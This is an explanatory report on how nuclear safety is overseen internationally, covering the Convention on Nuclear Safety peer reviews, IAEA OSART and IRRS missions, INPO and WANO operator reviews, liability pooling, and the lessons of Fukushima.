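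In December 2013, Switzerland then proposed a narrower change, an amendment to Article 18 of the CNS, which deals with the design and construction of plants. The amendment would have set safety targets for existing reactors as well as new ones. Many governments could accept the targets for new reactors, but countries with old reactors objected. They argued that modern safety features would be far too expensive to add, and in some cases impossible, so they would have to close the plants. The United States, which produced more nuclear power than any other country, led the resistance.

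European countries overwhelmingly supported the amendment, although many of them had old reactors too. For years their regulators had made owners upgrade their plants, which the owners could afford, Hibbs explains, because they sold electricity in highly regulated, monopolistic markets. American plants faced more competition. Their owners made fewer expensive design changes and relied on cheaper measures, which the industry and its regulators said were effective. The amendment would therefore have cost the Americans much more than the Europeans. Still, some European nuclear companies feared that their governments would ignore the differences between old and new designs.

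Companies that sell reactors also saw a commercial risk in the new rules, because their designs differ. The American AP1000 is meant to keep melted fuel inside the reactor vessel. The French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a "core catcher", a structure outside the vessel that holds the fuel if it escapes. Manufacturers urged their governments to ensure that the rules would not treat their own design as inadequate or give a competitor an advantage.

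These disputes make it hard to write a detailed standard that suits every reactor, but they do not explain why visits are voluntary. OSART teams already review plants of many designs, and the IAEA looks for experts who know the type of reactor under review. Safeguards inspectors also work at very different kinds of plant. Governments could have made OSART missions compulsory without agreeing on what should happen to melted fuel.

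The parties debated the amendment for eight days in April 2014 and could not agree, so they called a special conference in Vienna for February 2015. Even with American support, the amendment would have faced a long delay. It needed a two-thirds majority to pass and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties, at the time 58 of 77, to take effect. By the start of the conference, its opponents had made it almost certain that a non-binding statement would replace it.

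The result was the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. Under it, countries should design and build new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid releases that contaminate the surroundings for a long time. They should reassess existing plants regularly and make any reasonably practicable improvements in good time. The owners of an old reactor can therefore argue that an improvement costs too much to be "reasonably practicable". France's nuclear regulator, which had supported the amendment, complained that the outcome "does not strengthen the legal obligations of the signatory states".

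### Principle or bargain

The official reason for leaving safety to each country is that each state is fully responsible for its nuclear plants. In the foreword to a report by the IAEA's safety advisers, the agency's director general wrote that states "can only be advised, not relieved of this responsibility". A sensible worry behind this principle is that if an international inspector approves a reactor, the people who run it may feel less need to look for faults themselves.

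But the principle does not rule out compulsory inspection. Every country that follows the CNS already combines inspection with operator responsibility, because the treaty makes the operator primarily responsible for safety and requires the state to inspect the operator. A national inspector who finds a cracked pipe does not become responsible for running the plant. The IAEA's 1960 rules took the same approach internationally, providing for agency inspections while leaving responsibility with the state.

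A better argument against binding rules is that a standard every country must agree on may settle at a level the weakest can meet, and governments with stricter rules may then come under pressure to relax them. If the standard is high, the countries with the worst reactors may stay out. By 2015 every country that used nuclear power except Iran had joined the CNS, and a stricter treaty might have attracted fewer. Nobody can test this, because governments never tried a stricter treaty. The NPT is strict and has far more parties than the CNS, but most of its parties had no weapons programme to give up, whereas a country with old reactors would have had to spend money or lose electricity.

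The main reason is cost. A safeguards inspector who counts plutonium needs access and accurate records but seldom asks for a different reactor. A safety inspector might ask for a new containment building, and changes like that can multiply the capital cost of a plant. Cost also explains countries' positions on safety rules. In the 1990s a country without reactors would have paid almost nothing for binding rules and would have been better protected from accidents at its neighbours' reactors. The United States had 109 reactors in 1996, nearly twice as many as any other country, and would have paid the most. In 2015 the Europeans supported targets that many of their own plants were already spending money to meet.

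Sovereignty also matters, but mainly in combination with power. The countries that did most to shape the NPT exempted themselves from its most intrusive duties. Binding safety rules would have applied to American, Chinese and Russian power stations as much as to anyone's, and there was no obvious way to exempt the countries whose consent was most needed. China, India and the United States behaved as this explanation would predict, but Russia proposed compulsory reviews after Fukushima despite its large nuclear industry.

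So the division was a bargain, although it grew out of a real difference between the two dangers. Governments have their own reason to prevent accidents, which made it easier to defend leaving safety to them, but this did not force them to refuse inspections. Röhrlich similarly argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that throughout the history of non-proliferation, governments adopted what they could agree on, which was not always the most foolproof option. Governments can also agree to different terms, as the European Union did when it later made some peer reviews of nuclear safety compulsory for its members.

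## How do states review one another's nuclear safety?

States review one another's nuclear safety mostly on paper. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), they exchange reports and written questions every three years, then meet for two weeks in Vienna. Visits to plants, such as OSART missions, and to regulators, such as IRRS missions, take place only by invitation.

### What the convention requires

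Most of the treaty's duties concern what a government does at home. A party must license and inspect its plants, be able to suspend or revoke a licence, and give its regulator enough authority, money and skilled staff. It must also make sure that plants have tested emergency plans and that operators report significant incidents to the regulator. A few duties protect neighbouring countries. If a planned plant could affect them, the government must consult them about the site and give them the information they need to prepare for an emergency. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) reprints the treaty's full text.

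These duties are general, and many articles require a state only to take "the appropriate steps". Other parties can ask whether a regulator has enough inspectors, for example, but the treaty does not set a minimum number.

A state must also submit its report and attend the review meeting, but it does not have to question other states. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2017) listed sending questions among a party's obligations, but the 2024 edition mentions only their "possible submission".

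Because the treaty has no penalties, little happens to parties that ignore these basic duties. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), which the parties adopted at their latest review meeting, 13 of the 98 parties submitted no report and 11 did not attend. The summary names them, and in it the parties "highly encouraged" one another to take part fully. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so little information about reactors was lost.

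### One review cycle

The cycle that ended in April 2026 began with an organisational meeting in September 2024. The parties elected officers and divided themselves into seven "country groups", each of which would review its own members' reports. No officer may serve in a group that includes their own country.

Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), the parties formed groups by ranking countries by their number of reactors, placing the largest programmes in different groups and drawing lots for the other countries with reactors. This was meant to give every group a range of experience, but it also put rivals such as the United States, China and Russia in separate groups. A country outside a group can join the discussion of a report if it has sent substantive written questions about it. Otherwise it may only listen. Only the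 group's members take part in agreeing the findings. The parties have since changed how they form groups, and the current guidelines are in an IAEA text of March 2025, but the groups in 2026 still mixed large programmes with small ones.

National reports were due on 1 September 2025, seven and a half months before the meeting. France's regulator, ASNR, submitted its report on 28 August, according to *Convention on Nuclear Safety: France's report* (2026). Eleven parties missed the deadline, and only China among them had operating power reactors. A country's regulator normally writes the report with help from the companies that run the plants. In the United States, the regulator, the NRC, prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) with INPO, the industry's own review body.

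The other parties then had until 15 December to read the reports and send written questions. 65 parties sent 5,481 questions, an average of 84 each. The other 33 sent none, including Mexico, which has a nuclear plant.

Governments had to answer the questions by 16 March 2026. They answered 96% on time and left only 79 unanswered. A prompt answer may still not contain much. The reply rate was just as high in the previous cycle, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2023) noted that some of those replies came "without technical substance". When that happens, the other parties can only press for a better answer at the meeting.

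Before the meeting, an officer called a rapporteur drafts a Country Review Report on each country in the group, and that country can comment on the draft. At the meeting, each country gives a short presentation and answers questions, and the group discusses the report on that country. In 2026, 79 parties gave presentations to seven groups over five days, so each group covered more than two countries a day on average, and even a country with dozens of reactors could have had only a few hours.

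At the end of the discussion the group agrees on findings, which are of four kinds.

| Finding | What it means | Number in 2023 | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenge** | A difficult issue for the country, or a weakness it needs to correct | 201 | 164 |
| **Suggestion** | An action needed to carry out the convention's obligations better | 61 | 57 |
| **Area of good performance** | Something the country does well, even if others do it too | 241 | 207 |
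| **Good practice** | A proven measure that few other countries have adopted | 15 | 22 |

Suggestions are the most direct criticism, and in 2026 countries that gave a presentation received fewer than one each on average. One reason may be that a group decides by consensus and the country under review is a member. That country can refuse to accept a finding, although the Country Review Report should also record disagreements. Many of the challenges come from the countries' own reports.

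In 2026, Switzerland received one challenge, about keeping enough technical experts in the long term, and was credited with four areas of good performance. In ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), the head of the Swiss regulator said the findings showed that the country's safety remained high by international comparison. But these findings are a weak basis for comparing countries. The parties noted that review groups had used different evaluation methods, despite checklists meant to make them consistent. A country with three challenges may therefore have had a stricter group.

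The findings are more useful for following one country over time. In the national report it submits every three years, each government must describe what it has done about earlier challenges and suggestions, and regulators from other countries can ask why it has not done more.

In the second week, the rapporteurs present the findings to all the parties, and each country can respond. The parties then adopt a summary by consensus. The summary lists the countries that did not submit reports, but under the guidelines it does not identify which country a safety concern applies to.

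### What the public can see

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| **National report** | The government under review | All parties, and the public within 90 days after the meeting unless the government objects |
| **Questions and answers** | The other parties and the government under review | All parties, and the public if a government chooses to publish its own |
| **Country Review Report** | The country group | All parties |
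| **Summary report** | All parties, by consensus | Everyone |

National reports have become much easier to obtain. After the 2014 meeting, 36 countries and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) published theirs. In 2017 every party's report was public for the first time, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017).

The discussions in the country groups are confidential so that officials can speak frankly. In 2023 the parties decided against video links for these sessions after an IAEA study identified a risk to confidentiality. Anyone can read what most governments say about their own reactors, but usually not what other governments concluded about them.

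### The war in Ukraine

Because the summary requires consensus, any party can block it, including one that the others want to criticise. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, a year before the next review meeting. In the 2023 summary, the parties wrote that "One Contracting Party" could only partly fulfil its duties because of an armed conflict on its territory. Elsewhere they referred to "the situation in Ukraine" but did not mention Russia's part in it.

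In the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the EU's diplomatic service, 41 parties including the United States regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect the discussions. They said every country group had talked about what the invasion meant for nuclear safety.

By 2026 the dispute had spread to the national reports, because Russia claimed in its report that Zaporizhzhia was now under Russian jurisdiction. In the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), Britain argued that only Ukraine could report on the plant. It said that reporting by a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated an installation was "not credible" and could undermine the whole peer review, and it asked the meeting to reject such reporting.

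The parties settled on milder wording after what ENSI called "lengthy and hard-fought debates" and mediation by Switzerland. They wrote that one party had lost control of a nuclear installation because of armed conflict. A footnote says that some parties disagreed about the reporting on "ZNPP", the plant's initials, and refers readers to a separate report by the meeting's president. The new text was more specific than the 2023 text about what had happened to the plant. But the parties no longer named Ukraine when they discussed the war, and they still did not say who had taken control.

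In *Convention on Nuclear Safety - Tenth Review Meeting* (2026), Euratom and 26 European states welcomed this brief mention and condemned Russia's claim to the plant. Eleven other countries supported the statement, but not the United States, which had signed the 2023 one.

The war therefore did not prevent consensus in either year, but it kept the shared text vague. The technical work continued. Ukraine sent 276 questions to other parties in the 2026 cycle, more than three times the average, and Russia gave one of the three main presentations at a session on strengthening regulators, alongside South Korea and China. Keeping both countries involved helps if the purpose is to exchange experience, but the procedure could not establish how safe Zaporizhzhia was. Governments that wanted independent information about the plant had to rely on IAEA experts stationed there under a separate arrangement.

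### Following an OSART mission

In the 2023 summary, the parties also encouraged one another to invite IAEA missions regularly. An OSART mission lets reviewers spend time inside a plant, which reviews under the convention do not.

After the government asks for a mission, IAEA staff usually visit the plant to agree on the scope. According to the IAEA, a mission can cover the company's head office and large maintenance contractors as well as the plant. The plant then sends the team documents to read in advance.

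A typical team has about a dozen members, mostly experienced staff from plants and utilities in other countries, and stays for two to three weeks. Each reviewer takes one subject and works with a member of the plant's staff who knows it well. The reviewers read procedures, interview people and watch them work. Someone reviewing maintenance might read the instructions for servicing a pump, watch a crew do the job and ask why they skipped a step. The plant's expert can explain the omission or correct a misunderstanding before it becomes a finding.

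The team makes a recommendation where the plant falls short of the IAEA's standards. It may also suggest smaller improvements and point out good practices that other plants could copy. The plant's managers see a draft and can correct factual errors before the IAEA sends the final report to the government. The national regulator may then order the plant to act on the report.

A smaller team usually returns after about 18 months and judges whether the plant has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress or done too little. These follow-up visits became standard in 1989, and the IAEA had carried out 151 of them by December 2020. The agency analysed 35 visits from 2012 to 2018 and concluded that operators act promptly on the findings, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. The agency was assessing its own service, and the analysis covered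 only plants whose governments had invited the reviewers.

The missions are fairly rare. By June 2013 there had been 174 at 103 sites in 34 countries (IAEA, 2013), so even the sites that had a mission averaged fewer than two in 30 years. By the programme's 40th anniversary, the total was 218 missions in 37 countries, according to the IAEA. That is four or five a year since 2013, compared with at least one a month just after Chernobyl.

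### IRRS missions and rival states

An IRRS mission follows much the same steps but reviews the regulator. The regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's standards. Senior regulators from other countries then read the assessment, interview the regulator's staff and accompany its inspectors to see how they work. They make recommendations, and a team normally returns a few years later to see what has changed. The IAEA has invited an IRRS team to review the internal regulator that oversees radiation safety at its own laboratories.

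Rival nuclear powers host these missions and send experts on them. Russia's regulator hosted an IRRS team in 2009, and the American NRC hosted one in 2010. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* describes a 12-day mission to China, at the government's request, that covered all the facilities and activities under the country's regulator. The team consisted of four IAEA staff and 20 senior regulatory experts from 17 countries, including Russia and the United States, and Japan sent an observer.

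The American and Russian experts could question Chinese officials directly about how China licenses and inspects civil reactors. They did so as members of an IAEA team, which writes one joint report for the host country, so the mission produced no separate American or Russian judgement of China's regulator.

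## How do nuclear operators review one another?

Nuclear operators review one another by sending experienced staff into each other's plants. In the United States, INPO organises the visits, scores each plant from 1 to 5 and privately tells the utilities' chief executives the results. WANO runs similar reviews around the world. Neither has legal power over a reactor, so their influence depends on pressure from other companies, insurers and national regulators.

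### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

Before 1979, American nuclear utilities mostly kept to themselves. In Rees, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the industry based on well over one hundred interviews, officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself". The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island showed the utilities that they could not stay isolated, because it stopped the growth of the whole industry, including companies that had run their reactors well.

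In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees argues that each nuclear utility has a selfish reason to care how the others run their plants, because an accident at any one of them could turn the public and the government against them all. He wrote that the utilities came together "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government rules, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created INPO.

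According to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO now has 22 members, whose dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million. About 70 of its roughly 375 staff are on loan, mainly from utilities. Chief executives of the member companies sit on its board, so INPO answers to the people whose plants it reviews. Outsiders sit on an advisory council, which does not run INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

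### What happens in a review

American plants have a full review every four years by a team of about 18 to 25 people. This review counts as a WANO peer review. INPO usually makes a smaller visit halfway between full reviews.

The best public description of the process is *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission was considering whether oil companies should set up something like INPO. At the time, a third of a typical review team were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up and discussing its findings.

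The reviewers watch people at work and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They also look at maintenance, training, fire protection and how managers make decisions. They compare what they see with standards that INPO and WANO publish jointly, which often exceed legal requirements. For example, reviewers might criticize a crew that followed every rule but didn't question an odd instrument reading.

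The smaller visits can involve as few as four people, or more if the plant is doing badly. INPO introduced them in 2021, partly to reduce the burden on good plants. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's data, with one person typically watching about six plants for signs of decline.

At the end of a visit, the team meets the utility's chief executive. The reviewers often add subjective comments, including hunches about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance.

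### Scores and peer pressure

INPO rates plants from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 would lead to a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

Each year the head of INPO gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every plant's score. An executive whose plant scored a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO then congratulated the plants that scored a 1 and did not mention the others. A former senior manager compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

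The meeting puts pressure on the person who can pay for repairs or replace a plant's managers. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told reporters in 2010 that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about some of its coal plants. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

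Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders or use them to gain a commercial advantage. When a plant's experience could help others, INPO shares the lesson without naming the plant. INPO, like WANO, argues that this secrecy keeps reviews frank. But a frightening report about one plant could damage all the companies, so they have good reason to keep the public from hearing about a bad plant as well as to fix it.

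If a utility ignores INPO's concerns, INPO can take them to the utility's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and finally suspend the utility's membership.

INPO put heavy pressure on Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the plant, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response, so it sent more inspectors and letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO sharply criticised the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

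The case gave INPO a reputation for power, but INPO's letters did not bring about enough change until the NRC closed the plant. The company then needed the NRC's approval to restart, which made it much harder to ignore what its peers thought of the plan.

### Pooled liability

American utilities also share some of the cost of one another's accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that there would be money to compensate the public after an accident. It also limited the damages companies could have to pay, to encourage them to enter the industry (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021).

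The owner of a large power reactor must have its own liability insurance. If claims from an accident exceed that insurance, the owners of all such reactors fund a second layer of cover by paying retrospective premiums, up to a maximum for each reactor.

Suppose that 100 reactors belong to the pool and an accident leads to claims of $2 billion beyond the first layer of insurance. If the maximum allowed it, the owners would have to pay:

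$2 billion ÷ 100 reactors = $20 million per reactor

A company with ten reactors would owe $200 million even if it had run them perfectly and the accident had happened at another company's plant. Each owner therefore has a financial stake in the safety of the others' plants.

In an essay on insurance for AI, Reddy argues that this stake was part of the reason utilities created INPO. It can't have been enough by itself, because utilities already shared liability through the pool but did not start reviewing one another until after an accident. The standard policy for the second layer, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, dates from August 1977, more than two years before INPO existed.

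The political damage from Three Mile Island also seems to have mattered more than the compensation. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to an NRC background paper, whereas the public reaction helped stop the industry from growing for three decades. The law limits an owner's losses through the pool, but not the business it can lose if the public turns against nuclear power.

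### Insurance premiums and the regulator

A separate kind of insurance gives utilities a more immediate reason to listen to INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring utilities to carry insurance for stabilising and cleaning up their own sites after an accident. The minimum cover is $1.06 billion per site, and only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells this insurance.

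NEIL is a mutual insurer, so its customers are also its members. It charges lower premiums for plants with the best INPO scores. A utility must also belong to INPO or show NEIL that it has equally good oversight from elsewhere. As of 2011, no utility had tried the second option.

INPO membership is therefore less voluntary than it looks. A utility can legally leave INPO, but it still needs insurance, and NEIL, the only company that sells it, expects the utility to be a member. NEIL also seems to have gained more access to INPO's findings. In 2011 its staff could look at the scores in INPO's office but could not have copies. INPO now says that members have told it to give NEIL copies of their evaluation reports.

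The NRC inspects plants for compliance with the law, while INPO judges them against its own higher standards. If INPO finds a breach that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility to report it. If the utility does not, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. NRC staff can also watch some INPO reviews if the plant agrees. These limits make INPO's secrecy easier to defend.

The regulator also relies on INPO, using operating data that INPO collects and accepting the industry's accreditation of training programmes. NRC chair Ho Nieh told E&E News in April 2026 that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans to reduce NRC inspections. Peach Bottom suggests that reducing them could weaken INPO too, because a utility has less reason to fear its peers' criticism if the regulator is less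 likely to act on it.

### WANO

After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators formed a joint safety organization, as American operators had done after Three Mile Island. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, before the Cold War had ended, because Soviet and Western companies had both seen that an accident in one country could damage the industry everywhere.

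WANO has four regional centres, including one in Moscow and one in Atlanta. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, whose members include every American nuclear utility and two Chinese companies. Two Chinese plants that belong to the centre have brought new reactors into operation since 2019, a step the centre offers to help with. Political rivalry has therefore not stopped American and Chinese operators from belonging to the same centre, although INPO says US export controls have reduced what it can share with WANO.

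The regional structure has also made reviews uneven. WANO's chief executive told EPRI Journal (2017) that, after Fukushima, some people in the industry complained that the regional centres were applying WANO's programmes inconsistently, and that its London office took on checking them. WANO also tried a review across regional centres at the Rovno plant in Ukraine, some years before Russia's full-scale invasion. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine applauds WANO's pilot cross-centre review at Rovno* reports that the head of Ukraine's nuclear company called it "very useful".

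WANO made its biggest changes after Fukushima. In October 2011 its members voted unanimously for more frequent reviews, with sanctions for companies that did not comply (Kearney, 2011, *WANO expands scope of activities*). WANO had been reviewing each station at least every six years. It moved to every four years, with a follow-up visit after two, and began reviewing companies' head offices. Its reviews had concentrated on preventing accidents, and members now wanted them to cover limiting the damage from accidents too.

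The members also wanted WANO to look at how owners had upgraded the design of their plants. Nuclear Engineering International called this work "tricky" and noted that WANO's membership did not include the companies that design reactors. By 2018 WANO was using some design information to prepare its reviews, but it did not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). For example, WANO's reviewers might find that a crew has not practised for a flood, but they would not tell the owner to build a higher sea wall.

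WANO later announced that it had completed all 12 of its post-Fukushima projects and that its members had made about 6,000 safety improvements, as World Nuclear News reported in *WANO reports on post-Fukushima improvements*. The total is hard to interpret because it does not show how many of the improvements were major.

WANO has done more than 1,000 peer reviews in 35 years, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. That is several times the number of OSART missions, probably because WANO reviews every member on a regular schedule rather than by invitation. WANO now also collects data from more than 400 reactors every quarter and uses about 60 indicators, such as a growing maintenance backlog, to spot plants that may be getting worse.

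### The start-ups of 2026

It is unclear whether shared fate will be enough to bring new American reactor companies into the system. In April 2026, E&E News put questions about INPO to the nine companies in a US Department of Energy programme for new kinds of reactor. Only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

Another company, Oklo, hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes. Two companies replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not respond. An adviser to Aalo said it was "too early" for the company to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. He also questioned how well INPO's methods would suit such reactors.

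The companies have not necessarily rejected peer review. Many reactor start-ups have only designs and are years away from selling electricity. INPO was already talking to several start-ups outside the government programme. But the Department of Energy wanted reactors in the programme running by 4 July 2026, so some of the companies were in a hurry.

Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told E&E News that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape because they have not experienced its benefits. Established utilities know how expensive an unexpected shutdown is. INPO's Jeff Place said that recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million.

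Shared fate also matters less to start-ups than to utilities. A utility with ten working reactors could lose a great deal if a start-up had an accident, but the start-up has much less to lose from an accident at the utility and may worry more about running out of money before its first reactor works. So the companies with the strongest reason to want everyone in INPO already belong to it. Insurers may later persuade start-ups to join, because they use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

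### Conditions for the system to work

When the oil-spill commission asked whether oil companies could copy INPO, it found that they had the same need for it but differed from nuclear utilities in several ways. Its comparison and the history of INPO point to six conditions:

- An accident at one company has to hurt the others. Otherwise a well-run company has little reason to lend its best people to a badly run one.
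- There should be few members. INPO's 22 chief executives can meet in one room, and each can remember what the others promised the year before. The commission thought oil companies would find this harder because their industry was more fragmented.
- The members should not compete too directly. Some American nuclear plants now compete to sell electricity, but a better way to maintain a pump rarely wins customers from another utility. Oil companies worried more that reviewers would learn their technical secrets.
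- The plants have to be similar enough for a visitor to recognise a problem. American utilities run a small number of well-known designs at fixed sites, whereas oil companies keep moving to new places with new equipment.
- Staff need to be able to speak frankly in private.
- An outside regulator has to be able to act when a company ignores its peers.

WANO shows that peer review can survive when some of these conditions are weaker. It has far more members than INPO, they run many kinds of reactor, and no world regulator backs it. But WANO depends more than INPO on each company's willingness to act on its advice, because a bad INPO score can raise a company's insurance costs through NEIL, and the company also has to deal with the NRC.

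## Does nuclear peer review work?

Peer review has probably made nuclear plants safer, though nobody has managed to measure by how much. It has been much worse at warning outsiders. In 2007 an international team called Japan's nuclear regulator "effectively independent", less than four years before the Fukushima accident. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO had been reviewing that plant for years but kept its reports private, so the plant's neighbours got no warning from them.

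### Better results at American plants

Supporters of INPO usually point to how well American reactors run now. In 1980, INPO's first full year, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns. By the early 2000s, many reactors went a year without one. Over the same period, the average capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it could generate at full power all year, rose from about 56% to about 90%.

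Unplanned shutdowns matter for safety because they often mean that something has failed. But every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so nobody can compare plants that had peer review with similar plants that did not. A lot else also changed in those years.

Three Mile Island led the NRC to regulate more strictly at the same time as it led utilities to create INPO. State regulators also refused more often to let utilities pass operating costs on to their customers, which gave owners another reason to avoid breakdowns. And owners began to run their reactors for about 18 months between refuelling stops instead of 12. This raises the capacity factor even if the plant is no better run. Suppose that refuelling takes two months and nothing else interrupts the reactor:

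12 months running ÷ 14 months in total = 86%

18 months running ÷ 20 months in total = 90%

In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in nuclear power started buying plants from smaller utilities. Owners also closed some of the worst plants, which improved the average without making any of the remaining plants safer.

In her master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) tried to separate INPO's effect from everything else. She built a computer model of how information flows between INPO and the industry, then linked it to an existing model of a single nuclear utility to simulate what a utility learns from INPO and how this changes its performance. According to E&E News, MIT modelling from that year showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected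 shutdowns and more time at full output, even when the work was aimed at safety.

A simulation can show how shared lessons might reduce shutdowns. But its results depend on how much the modeller assumes utilities learn from INPO, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of real plants would be. Individual cases provide a little more evidence. At Peach Bottom, for example, INPO's complaints clearly contributed to a change of management, although the NRC also had to close the plant.

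Insiders have little doubt that nuclear peer review works. NRC chair Ho Nieh told E&E News that today's levels of safety and reliability are possible because of INPO, though this view also helps him defend his plan to reduce NRC inspections.

A good reliability record does not rule out a rare, severe accident. In its report for the 2008 review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), the Government of Japan reported an average of only 0.5 unplanned shutdowns per reactor per year over the three years to March 2007. Japanese operators also took an active part in WANO. But the shutdown rate could not have shown that the Fukushima Daiichi plant had too little protection against a tsunami.

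The follow-up visits after OSART missions come closer to measuring improvement. The IAEA has found that operators act promptly, which is good evidence that plants take the advice. But a follow-up team mainly checks the faults the first team listed, so its findings are not evidence that the first team found the most important ones.

### What governments think of the safety convention

The most systematic study of the CNS is *Nuclear Safety* (2010), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO sent a survey to 64 parties to the convention and received 32 completed replies. It also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, nine of which had completed the survey, so it heard from 40 parties in all.

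Nearly all the parties that replied called the convention very or somewhat useful for safety, in their own country and worldwide. These parties ran 404 of the world's 437 power reactors. They most often credited the treaty's requirements to have a strong, independent regulator and to write a national report every three years. Representatives of China and Pakistan said the convention had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent. NRC officials said having to write for foreign readers made regulators and operators reconsider even routine procedures.

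The examples of actual change were modest. After other countries asked about its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss the costs and benefits of stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant owners, but it did not agree to adopt the limits.

GAO's survey also measured opinions, and its respondents represented the governments under review. GAO promised not to identify anyone's answers, which probably made the respondents more candid. But an official who has spent months on a national report has reason to think the effort was worthwhile, and may not know whether it made an accident less likely.

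Half of the parties that replied said the convention was less useful because it had no performance metrics, or agreed measures of progress that countries would include in their reports. Without these, it is hard to tell from one report to the next whether a country's reactors are getting safer. GAO recommended that the US State Department encourage other parties to use such metrics. Five years later, Hibbs concluded that the convention's success "can't really be quantified".

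In the same survey, about two-thirds of the governments that replied said the public probably or definitely should not watch the review meetings, and some parties told GAO that confidentiality had made their reports more comprehensive. Most respondents still wanted the public to see more of the results. At the time, the public got only a short summary of each meeting. The 2008 summary mentioned concerns about the independence of some countries' regulators, which is of limited use to a reader who wants to know about a particular country.

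Governments could publish their own reports on the IAEA's website, but fewer did so in 2008 than in 2005, even though more countries had joined by then. GAO counted 30 reports in 2005 and gave both 26 and 28 as the figure for 2008. Eight countries, including Japan, posted a report in 2005 but not in 2008.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* explains that the government had set NISA up inside the ministry's agency for planning the country's energy supply.

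In June 2007 an IRRS mission reviewed NISA at Japan's request. Its outside experts came from nine countries, including China, France and the United States. They spent six days in Japan, mostly in Tokyo, and some of them spent one day at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The team's report, IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), lists 17 good practices, 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions.

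The team knew that NISA was part of the economy ministry. It noted that the law required the economy minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted, and it judged NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency. Its only advice on this point was that the legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly. After the accident, The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) said that the IAEA had given "the same advice in 2007" about independence and clear roles, which was only half right. The 2007 team told Japan to clarify how NISA's role differed from that of a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, but it did not advise separating NISA from the ministry.

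Much of the team's other advice was good. The team said that inspectors should be able to enter a plant, question people and see documents at any time, instead of only during the inspection periods that the law prescribed. It also said that NISA should make sure operators learned from foreign plants, and should keep developing its approach to accidents more severe than those a plant is designed to withstand.

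Japan did not act on the advice about inspectors, according to Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator quoted in Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016). Japan also did not invite the usual follow-up mission before the accident, so no foreign team returned to ask why it had not acted.

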